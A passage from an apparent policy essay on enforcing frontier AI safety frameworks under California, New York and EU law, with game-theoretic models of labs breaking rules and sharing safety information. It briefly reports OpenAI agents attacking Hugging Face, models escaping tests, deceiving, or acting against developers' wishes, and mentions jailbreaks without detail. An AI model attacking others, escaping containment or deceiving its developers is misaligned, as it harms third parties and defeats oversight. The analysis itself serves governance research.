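
The most likely source is therefore an employee. Somebody on the biological risk team knows that the test did not happen, and California law protects that person if they tell the Attorney General. In New York, any protection would have to come from other laws. The Attorney General would then decide whether to sue. If the state sued and won, the developer would pay a penalty, but neither state's Act provides for taking the untested model off the market.

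The developer could more easily avoid the test by changing its framework. SB 53 lets a company remove the test if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not specify which version binds the company in the meantime, so it is unclear whether a company could drop the test, release the model the next day and publish the explanation a month later. A court might well hold it to the version on its website, but a company in a hurry could take that risk. New York copied the 30-day rule.

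European law differs in that the law itself imposes the duty to assess systemic risk, whatever the company has promised. A signatory to the Code that skips the test has departed from the plan it offered as proof of compliance, and the Commission can ask how else it assessed the risk. If the company has a good answer, such as an equally strong test under another name, it may still be in compliance. Deleting the promise would not help much, since the duty would remain. A company that never signed the Code would face much the same question but would have to persuade the Commission from scratch that its methods are adequate.

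### The incentive to be vague

Suppose one developer promises to run a named test on every model and to hold back any model that scores above a stated level, while another promises only to "assess biological risks as appropriate". If both skip the test, California can probably fine the first, but it would struggle to show that the second broke any promise. The more specific promise carries more legal risk, which gives developers a reason to write vague ones.

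This problem follows from the design of the law. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. They need only explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risk. California also left out the approval step in Braithwaite's model, so a framework takes effect without any official's agreement. SB 53 therefore leaves the content of the rules almost entirely to the companies, with the state stepping in later to judge and punish violations.

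The rule on changes probably makes this worse, because a company that weakens a strict promise has to publish the change and defend it, which is embarrassing. A company can avoid this by being vague from the start. For a developer writing its first framework, the legally safest course is to promise little and perhaps do more in practice.

Supporters of these laws can reasonably reply that publication lets people see when a framework is vague. According to SB 53's opening findings, transparency can "advance accountability, competition, and public trust". A journalist can compare two frameworks, and a bank choosing a supplier can ask why one developer names its tests and the other doesn't. Rivals have an obvious reason to point out the difference. A vague framework could also count against its developer in court after an accident. SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so people suing over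 the harm could argue that a careful developer would have done what its competitors had already promised in writing.

How much this helps depends on whether anyone acts on the comparison. Most customers choose a model for what it can do and what it costs, and few will read ten sections on risk management. The courtroom argument is stronger, but it applies only after someone has been hurt. The frameworks also have no common format, so two companies may use the same word for different tests. Publication is worth having, and it gives companies some reason to be specific, but it seems unlikely to outweigh a lawyer's advice to avoid specific promises because nobody can sue over a promise the company never made.

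The ban on misleading statements limits the problem a little. If the second developer claims to assess biological risks and in fact does nothing, its vague sentence may be misleading. New York's demand for detail should help too, provided that the Attorney General or the new office is willing to say when a framework is not detailed enough. The EU has the best remedy of the three, because a company must comply with the Act as well as its own framework, and an empty framework is poor evidence that it complies with the Act. But the Commission has to judge whether a company's methods are good enough, which again requires public officials who understand frontier models.

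### Enforcement so far

There appears to have been no lawsuit under SB 53 by early December 2026, though the law was less than a year old and may not have had a suitable case yet. The first big test of an AI company's conduct in California came in November, when the state sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance rather than laws written for AI. The office's earlier *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) mentions continued monitoring of the AI industry's compliance with California laws.

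New York is still preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Its financial regulator opened registration for large developers on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced an enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The unit should make lawsuits more likely, because its staff will be responsible for reading the frameworks. The European Commission has had its powers for only four months and does not appear to have announced a fine under them.

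Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York's borrowing from California makes this plausible. If California accepts vague frameworks, New York will find it harder to insist on better ones, because a company is unlikely to write a separate framework for each state.

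### Could Washington override the states?

On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's aim of a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones". Such an override is called preemption, which means that a valid federal law displaces state laws that conflict with it.

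The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has opposed each federal attempt since then. It contends that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Its claim about the president is strong, because a president can order officials to go to court but cannot repeal a state's law. The claim about agencies is more debatable, because a federal regulation can displace state law if Congress gave the agency the power to make it. The dispute would be over whether any agency has that power for frontier AI.

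Congress could override state AI laws by statute. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt those laws for three years and write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). One safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). No general override appears to have become law by early December, and New York was still setting up its enforcement in November.

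The effect of an override would depend on what replaced the state laws. OpenAI's June plan would copy them into federal law, so companies would still have to keep their published promises and only the enforcer would change. A ban on state laws with no federal replacement would make American companies' frameworks largely voluntary again. Even a three-year ban would last nearly as long as safety frameworks have existed.

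Both state laws allow a milder solution. California and New York can each accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own if it is at least roughly as strict. A company that chose the federal standard and then broke it would still be violating state law. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. That exception could matter more as the government buys more AI, because the federal government could exempt a company from part of the law through a contract, without a vote in Congress.

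## Why would a company break rules it helped to write?

A company can sincerely want a safety rule because it also binds rivals, help to write it, and still do better by breaking it. It gains most from breaking the rule when those rivals comply. Good safety measures also take a lot of resources. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company was introducing monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. A rival without such monitoring can use that computing power to train a better model.

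### Two companies and one rule

Imagine that two companies, A and B, agree to spend a month testing each new model before release. The table gives each company's profit, in billions of dollars, from its next model. The figures are invented.

| | B keeps the rule | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rule | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 2, B earns 7 |
| A breaks the rule | A earns 7, B earns 2 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

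If B keeps the rule, A can break it, release a month early, win some of B's customers and earn 7 instead of 5. If B breaks the rule, A earns 2 by keeping it and 3 by breaking it. So A does better by breaking the rule whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both break it and earn 3, although they would have earned 5 each by keeping it. Neither gains a lead, and both suffer from the extra accidents and the loss of public trust. Scholz saw the same prisoner's dilemma between a regulator and a company, but here it is between two companies.

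These numbers are the same whether or not a company helped write the rule. If anything, a company that helped draft it knows best which clauses nobody can check. The table also leaves out losses to the public. If a skipped test leads to a catastrophe, people outside both companies bear most of the loss, so a breach is worse for society than it looks from the companies' profits alone.

### How large must the penalty be?

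Now add a government that punishes breaches. Let G be what a company gains by breaking the rule, p the chance that the government catches and punishes it, and F everything it then loses. If B keeps the rule, A earns 5 by keeping it too and 7 − p × F, on average, by breaking it. Keeping the rule is better when 5 is larger than 7 − p × F, which means that p × F must be larger than 2. In general:

p × F > G

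Braithwaite took a similar comparison from Viscusi and Zeckhauser, but it used the cost of meeting a standard instead of the value of a lead over rivals.

Suppose a company can gain a month's lead worth $2 billion by breaking a rule, and the chance of detection is 30 per cent. To deter the company, the penalty must exceed $2 billion ÷ 0.3, or about $6.7 billion. It would have to exceed $20 billion if the chance of detection were 10 per cent, and about $2.2 billion if it were 90 per cent. California can impose at most $1 million for one violation of a safety framework. At a 30 per cent chance of detection, that penalty would deter a company only if the violation gained it a lead of less than about six and a half minutes.

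To punish a breach, the government must detect it, prove it and decide to act on it. If inspectors catch 30 per cent of breaches and the government punishes half of those, p is only 15 per cent and the penalty has to exceed $13.3 billion. Taking away only the gain would not deter the company. If the government forces it to withdraw its model until the $2 billion advantage has gone, but catches only 30 per cent of breaches, the company loses $0.6 billion on average and still gains a net $1.4 billion.

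A large penalty can still be too small to make both companies comply. If the penalty is $5 billion and the chance of paying it is 30 per cent, the expected penalty is $1.5 billion. A would still break the rule if B kept it, because A would earn $5.5 billion instead of $5 billion. But if B broke it, A would do better to keep it, because breaking it would earn A only $1.5 billion instead of $2 billion. The likely outcome is that one company cheats while the other complies and loses customers, which makes complying look unattractive.

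The condition assumes that managers know they are breaking the rule and weigh the odds. Some will instead be optimistic. A manager who is sure that the model is safe may regard a test as a formality and skip it, and a penalty won't deter someone who doesn't think of skipping it as a breach.

### When the same companies meet again

AI companies release new models every few months, so a company that breaks the rules today can lose its rivals' cooperation later. That risk is the best theoretical reason to expect a voluntary agreement to hold.

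Suppose each company keeps the rule until the other breaks it, then abandons it for good. If A breaks the rule, it gains 2 once but loses 2 on every later model, because each company then earns 3 instead of 5. Let d be the weight A gives to its next release relative to the present one. The later losses are worth 2d ÷ (1 − d) to A today, which is at least as much as the gain of 2 when d is at least one half. Most companies give their next release more weight than that, so they could keep the rule without government involvement.

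But A's rivals have to notice the breach. If they find out only after two releases, A has collected its gain twice, and d must be at least 0.71. If they find out only after five, d must be at least 0.87.

Cooperation also depends on the companies expecting the game to continue. If AI is speeding up its own development, as Amodei believes, a company might conclude that whoever leads at a critical moment will stay ahead permanently. Suppose it would normally give its next release 90 per cent of the weight of this one, but thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that this release will settle the race. Then d falls to 0.495 (0.9 × 0.55), just below one half, and cooperation fails.

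Members of a price cartel retaliate against a cheat by cutting their prices, which benefits the public, but AI companies that retaliate by dropping their safety tests put the public in more danger. A punishment that hurts only the offender, such as a complaint to a regulator that can act on it, would be better.

Customers who leave a company after it is caught breaking the rule increase F without any help from the government. If enough customers care about safety, they can turn the situation into what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each company does best by copying the other. Suppose A loses 3 in sales when it breaks the rule alone, because customers can move to a more careful B. A then earns 4 instead of 7, so it does better to keep the rule as long as B keeps it. If both companies break the rule, customers have nowhere better to go, so A loses no sales this way and still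 does better to break the rule when B does. Each company would keep the rule if it were confident that the other would, so an independent check might achieve more than a huge fine.

Which game the companies are in probably depends on the type of danger. A business customer soon notices if a coding agent deletes files, and can switch to a competitor. But it can hardly tell whether a model's protections against biological weapons work well, and the victims of an attack would mostly be other people. So customers are likely to enforce reliability fairly well but protection against catastrophes poorly.

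### *Racing to the Precipice*

In the two-company game, the runner-up still earns something and there is always another release. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies a harsher race, in which only the first team to build a powerful AI wins.

Each of n teams has a level of capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e is "enmity", which runs from 0, if the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much capability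 matters. When it is low, the team that takes the fewest precautions usually wins.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. They first assume that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level, s, by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. But with n teams, the team would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races lowering its safety makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make every team less careful.

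Suppose instead that the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must reduce its own safety to s − D, which is then its chance of success. Staying behind is worth s × (1 − e) to it. It stays behind as long as s is no more than D ÷ e, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. If the second team is close behind, D is nearly zero, and the leader takes almost no precautions.

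The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for three sample races:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bitter rivals, skill matters (e = 1, µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five bitter rivals, skill matters (e = 1, µ = 2) | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two milder rivals, skill matters little (e = 0.5, µ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

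Surprisingly, the race in this model is always safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team without that knowledge takes moderate precautions, but once it learns that a rival is close, it has a reason to drop them. The last row shows that more knowledge is not always worse. When rivals are less hostile and skill matters little, full openness can be safer than a race in which each team knows only its own strength.

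The percentages come from a simplified model and aren't forecasts. The model has a single prize, one round, no enforcer and no customers who care about safety, and it assumes that precautions always slow a team down. In the real market, a developer in second place still sells its AI models. The market becomes more like the model if managers come to believe, even wrongly, that self-improving AI will give the leader a permanent advantage, because that belief affects how they behave.

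The finding about information also concerns capability, so it is not a good argument against telling rivals about safety. A company has a reason to hurry if it learns that its rival is a week behind, but learning that the rival has run every test gives it a reason to run its own. The two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice, because competitors can also learn how good a model is from a report that it has reached a dangerous threshold. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder the trust rivals need to reach any agreement.

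### What companies plan to do about careless rivals

Several companies have written down what they would do if a competitor released a dangerous model without proper safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its own safeguards in that case, once it has rigorously confirmed the facts. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admit the change, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim. The clause drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2025). It may not last, because OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks.

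Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a looser provision. Google may consider what other public models can do, and how well their developers protect them, when it decides whether the risk of releasing a model that criminals could misuse is acceptable. Google reasons that "if other models are similarly capable and have few mitigations", its own release probably adds little risk. The provision doesn't require Google to disclose that it relied on a rival's weak safeguards, or to stay ahead of that rival.

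The reasoning is sound up to a point. If a terrorist can already get the same help from an unprotected model, strict safeguards on Google's model achieve little. But this works only for misuse. A model that escapes its developer's control adds a danger of its own, however many careless models are already on the market. Google seems to recognise this, because the framework leaves rivals' safeguards out when it deals with releasing models that could automate AI research or act against their developers' wishes. (It does still compare security against theft with what other developers provide.)

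Safeguards tied to those of rivals can also weaken step by step. Suppose one company releases a powerful model with almost no protection. A second lowers its safeguards to just above that level, and a third can then cite two capable models with weak protection as grounds for lowering its own. Each has followed its own framework. Under California's SB 53, a company that uses such a clause may not have broken any rule, because the clause is part of its framework.

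Anthropic changed its position the most. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's old policy defined capability levels and the protections each would need, and committed the company to pause development if it could not provide them. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The reason given is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while careless ones went ahead, the careless ones would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

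An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations involving highly capable models or better safeguards elsewhere. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If all its leading competitors can make such a case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If one competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

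In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay in the most dangerous case, when a careless rival is close behind. The company has said since April that it "may consider" a pause in other circumstances, but that wording does not commit it to one. In terms of the game, Anthropic promises to keep the rule if the others do, or if it is so far ahead that it would lose little by doing so. A sensible player in an assurance game behaves this way, and it leaves the public depending on the least careful of the leading companies.

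An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Yet Anthropic gave up the pledge before anyone had tested it. Its policy says that the situation the company fears, in which careful developers stop while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

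People close to the company disagree about whether this counts as breaking a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the change. It points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers made none. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replies that Anthropic's employees had never described the policy as conditional and that the change is "massive". The insider can be right about the text and the commenter about the impression it gave. For a rival or a government deciding how much to rely on such a pledge, that impression matters less than the power to revise, which every company with a voluntary framework has.

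Some revisions add commitments. The rewritten policy also introduced regular public risk reports and outside reviews of them. Some earlier changes are harder to judge, because Anthropic gave reasonable explanations that a company under commercial pressure would also give. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between full assessments of a model from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led its teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders, saying the models in question didn't warrant that protection.

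### Have companies kept their promises?

The most careful count of kept promises covers an earlier White House accord. In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the accord's own words. Two researchers scored every company on each indicator from what it had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The two had agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, which suggests that some of the promises were vague.

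The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta scored 67, Nvidia 50 and Apple 13. The worst results were for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another; the scores it reports for individual companies fit 17.)

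A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, which doesn't show that a company broke a promise. The companies had mostly not promised to publish such evidence, and there are good reasons to keep security measures secret. Some high scores are equally doubtful. Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92 per cent, partly because several that made no such models received full marks.

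Companies visibly kept the promises that helped them sell models, much as one would expect from the game. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had shared non-public information with the government.

Another result fits the game less well. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes the leading developers, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41. If competition alone made companies careless, those in the closest race should have scored worst. They may have scored better because they have more money, larger safety teams and more journalists watching them. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the companies that signed first were already doing more of what they promised, in which case some of the "kept" promises only described existing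 practice.

A promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check. Sixteen companies made that promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By December 2025 only twelve frameworks existed, so at least eight of the twenty companies had not published one.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored those twelve documents against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The scores cover companies' written commitments rather than their practice, and a young industry was always likely to do badly against nuclear power's standards. The study still measures how much of a framework an outsider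 could hold a company to. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing development. Several measure their own risk against that of competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could weaken standards across the industry over time.

They also calculated that a company adopting the best practices found among the twelve would score 51 per cent, almost three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, meaning who decides and who checks. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Competition is a poor excuse for this, because appointing a risk officer costs a frontier developer almost nothing and gives its rivals no lead. It seems more likely that companies left these measures out because nobody had required them, in which case modest pressure might be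 enough to change that. The Joint Commitment's demand for internal teams and audits is at least aimed at a real gap.

### Can companies compete to be safer?

Amodei has long argued that they can. He says Anthropic aimed to make safety "something on which AI companies compete" and so create a "race to the top". If a careful company succeeds commercially, its rivals have to match its safeguards to keep their customers and staff. Anthropic hopes to change the payoffs in the table so that keeping the rule is more profitable than breaking it.

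There is some evidence that competition leads AI companies to adopt each other's safety practices. Eleven companies followed Anthropic in publishing a safety framework. Within days of Amodei's promise to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman called it a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Competition also gets some faults fixed quickly. *Don't rely on a race to the top* gives the example of a chief executive who, after users complained about a model, promised on a Sunday that his company was working on fixes, "some today".

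The same essay makes the best argument against relying on this. Pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. Meta's framework came 17 months after Anthropic's, a delay that matters more in frontier AI than for most products because several generations of models can come out in that time. *Racing to the Precipice* strengthens this argument. In its model, only the winner's precautions matter, and a team improves its chance of winning by taking fewer of them. A race to the top could raise the industry's average safety while leaving the most dangerous model as dangerous as before.

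Rivals also tend to copy what is easy, such as publishing a document. The documents' low scores suggest that many companies imitated the form of Anthropic's framework more than its content. Giving evaluators access is harder, since outsiders may see a company's secrets and mistakes, so it will be a better test of the theory. OpenAI's promise would be stronger evidence once the evaluators had their badges and laptops.

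Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is harsher. He accepts that Amodei means what he says, but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. The fate of the pause pledge supports the claim about revision. The benefit to Anthropic is weaker evidence than Karpf suggests, because in a race to the top the careful company is supposed to benefit, which gives the others a reason to follow. Karpf makes a better point about the comparison with banking, where supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it.

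Amodei no longer seems to disagree. He now warns that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make the risks of AI worse, and he wants governments to make his rivals accept outside evaluators too. OpenAI's Altman and Brockman take a similar position in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. They defend competition because it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, but they also propose safety standards that all developers would share.

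OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which the simple game would not lead anyone to expect. It says the pause hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It has also put off selling shares to the public this year while it continues that work. So a leading developer will sometimes accept a loss that its rivals don't share. But the pause came after the Hugging Face attack, when the danger was public and a second failure could have ruined the company. A risk that only its own safety staff could see would have put far less pressure on it to stop.

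## Why do AI companies hold back safety information from each other?

When only one company knows about a danger, its rivals can't guard against it. Suppose a company finds that a string of odd characters makes its model explain how to produce nerve gas, and that the same string works on competitors' models. If it warns them, they can block the string the same day. But the company paid for the team that found the problem, and its rivals would get the result free. The warning would also reveal that the company's own safeguards had failed. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, makes a similar point in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which says that information sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear "regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage, or legal liability".

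### What there is to share

Safety information ranges from lists of suspicious accounts to a company's most valuable trade secrets. The table orders it by how much a company usually loses by sharing it, from least to most.

| Information | Who benefits if the company shares it | What a rival could learn | Does safety require sharing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack reports: who is misusing or attacking models, and how | Every developer the attacker tries next | Very little | Yes, within hours or days |
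| Ways around safeguards, often called jailbreaks | Every developer whose models have the same weakness | Where the company's safeguards are weak | Yes, but privately, until developers have fixed them |
| Safety incidents, such as a model escaping from a test | Developers that run similar tests, and the public | How the company tests its models, and what it got wrong | Yes, at least the cause |
| Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | Governments, and developers about to reach the same level | How strong an unreleased model is | The warning, yes; detailed scores can go to government alone |
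| Safety methods | Every developer and the public | Sometimes, how to build a better product | Often |
| Training data, algorithms and model weights | Mainly rivals and thieves | Almost everything | Hardly ever |

AI companies can share attack reports with little harm to themselves because the culprit is usually an outsider. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists eight that OpenAI published between February 2024 and October 2025, on subjects such as phishing, malware and a covert Iranian influence operation. Rivals can learn from these reports what to look for, and publishing them also makes OpenAI look vigilant.

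Capability results are harder to share. If a company warns that its next model can plan a cyberattack unaided, governments get time to prepare, but rivals also learn that they have fallen behind. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that learn a rival is close may drop their precautions. A company can reduce this problem by giving its scores to a government office and telling rivals only how to run the test.

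Safety methods differ in how much sharing them would help a rival. A better way to screen questions about viruses would give a rival little commercial help. But many methods that make a model safer also make it more useful. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, OpenAI (2025) found that models trained to reason before answering tended to do best on the safety tests. A company would find it hard to explain how it makes such models safe without also revealing something about how it trains them to reason.

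The secrets that companies guard most closely are at the bottom of the table, and safety seldom requires sharing them with competitors. Giving a rival a copy of model weights, for example, would only create another place for thieves to steal them from. An outside auditor may need to see these secrets, but a competitor doesn't. Protecting trade secrets is therefore a weak reason for not sharing a jailbreak or the cause of an accident.

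### Reasons to keep quiet

The most obvious reason is that a company could lose its advantage over competitors by sharing what it knows, which applies mainly to safety methods and capability results. A company may also win customers when a rival's model fails, so if it knows how to prevent the failure, it has a commercial reason not to tell the rival.

Free-riding discourages sharing even between companies that wish each other well. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* notes that no mechanism rewards a firm for sharing information about cyberattacks, and that competitors can use it without sharing any of their own. A company that expects to receive its rivals' findings anyway has less reason to pay for its own research.

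The Congressional Research Service adds that a firm may hide an attack because it fears for its sales or share price. In AI, publishing safety findings can hurt the reputation of the more careful company. A developer that searches hard for signs of deception in its models will find more than one that barely looks, so it will look more dangerous if both publish what they find.

Lawyers also object to sharing safety information because a message warning rivals about a fault is a dated record that the company knew about it, which anyone harmed later can use in court. California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026 has probably made the industry's legal departments more aware of this risk. Companies also worry that exchanging information with competitors could break competition law, although OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company needed no antitrust waiver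 to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)).

Security is the one reason that also serves the public. A collection of working jailbreaks is useful to criminals, and each additional company that holds a copy is another place it could leak from. But a company can also call a report too sensitive to share when it is merely embarrassing, and outsiders find it hard to check.

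### When does sharing pay?

Economists worked on this problem when the US government began encouraging companies to pool information about hackers. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modelled two firms that each decide how much to spend on protection. They deliberately left out rivalry, so neither firm gains when the other is hacked, and any reluctance to share in the model comes from free-riding alone.

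Here is a version with invented numbers. A safety failure would cost company A or company B $100 million. A company with z million dollars' worth of protection has a chance of failure of 1 ÷ (1 + z). Its protection consists of what it spends itself plus, if the other company shares its findings, half of what the other spends. (Only half, because some findings apply only to the model they came from.)

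A company on its own minimises its total cost, 100 ÷ (1 + z) + z, by choosing z = 9. It spends $9 million and has a 10 per cent chance of failure, which costs it $10 million on average, so its total cost is $19 million. If both companies share, each can spend $6 million and receive another $3 million worth of protection from the other. The chance of failure is still 10 per cent, but each company's total cost falls to $16 million.

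Now suppose A stops sharing and B doesn't. B receives nothing, so it spends the full $9 million. A receives half of that, so it spends only $4.5 million of its own, and its total cost is $14.5 million.

| Total cost, in millions of dollars | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A pays 16, B pays 16 | A pays 19, B pays 14.5 |
| A withholds | A pays 14.5, B pays 19 | A pays 19, B pays 19 |

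A gains indirectly from withholding, because B then has to do more of the research itself and A gets half of it. If B withholds too, A pays 19 whether or not it shares. So in a single round, withholding never costs A anything and sometimes saves it money. In Gordon and colleagues' model, firms that are free to choose share nothing, although both would be better off if someone forced them to share.

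Withholding safety information is a milder problem than the temptation to break a safety rule. A company that keeps a rule while its rival breaks it loses customers, but A loses nothing by sharing when B withholds, so a small reward for sharing could be enough. Repeated dealings also help. If B responds to A's silence by no longer sharing with A, A gains 1.5 once and loses 3 in every later round. A should then keep sharing if it gives the next round at least a third of the weight of the current one. But B may take a long time to notice A's silence, because it can't see what A knows. If B needs five rounds to find out, the required weight rises from a third to about 0.8.

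In this example, sharing doesn't make the public safer. The chance of failure is 10 per cent in every cell of the table, because the companies use what they learn from each other to cut their own spending. Gordon and colleagues show that sharing can make breaches rarer, slightly more common or no different, depending on how far a firm can use its partner's findings in place of its own work.

Even companies that share safety information spend too little on safety, because each ignores the benefit to the other. If A and B both spent $7.5 million instead of $6 million, the chance of failure would fall to about 8 per cent and each company's total cost would fall to $15.7 million. A sharing agreement therefore works better alongside a minimum standard that stops companies from cutting back on their own safety work.

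Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each firm for the other's actual losses and paying it a fixed subsidy in return. Each firm would then lose as much from the other's failures as from its own, so it would have a strong reason to warn the other. Someone would have to measure those losses, which is feasible for a stolen customer database but much less so for a catastrophe that mostly harms people outside both companies.

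Customers' reactions can give firms a reason to share. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two firms that choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then compete on price. When firm A shares, customers trust firm B's product more, so B can charge more for it, which reduces the pressure on A to cut its own price. This effect is strongest when the two products are close substitutes, so fierce competitors may gain the most from sharing. Large firms also gain more than small ones, and when one firm shares more, the other has a reason to do the same.

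Gal-Or and Ghose weigh this benefit against the risk that the shared information leaks and frightens customers away. They assume the risk eventually outweighs the benefit, so the firms in their model never share everything. If one firm's sharing reduces demand for the other's product instead of raising it, neither shares anything.

The hopeful version seems to fit frontier AI, where a few large companies sell similar products. But the effect depends on customers noticing the improvement and paying for it, so AI companies are probably more willing to share information about hackers and stolen data than about tests for deception. Customers also pay higher prices in the hopeful version.

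### What do AI companies share now?

AI companies share safety information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities specific to frontier AI. The companies' experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out what it should cover, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

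The agreement covers roughly the attack reports, jailbreaks and capability results in the table above. It has no separate category for safety incidents, although some would count as evidence of a model acting autonomously. Recipients may use the information for nine purposes, all related to safety or security, such as testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for emergencies. This limit is meant to reassure companies that their warnings won't be used to improve a rival's product. The limit is hard to enforce because an engineer who has read how a competitor's model fails can't forget it when designing a new model.

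Some evidence suggests that companies use the channel. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, reports that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for questions about biology and hacking that could have a harmless or harmful purpose. In May the Forum said the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

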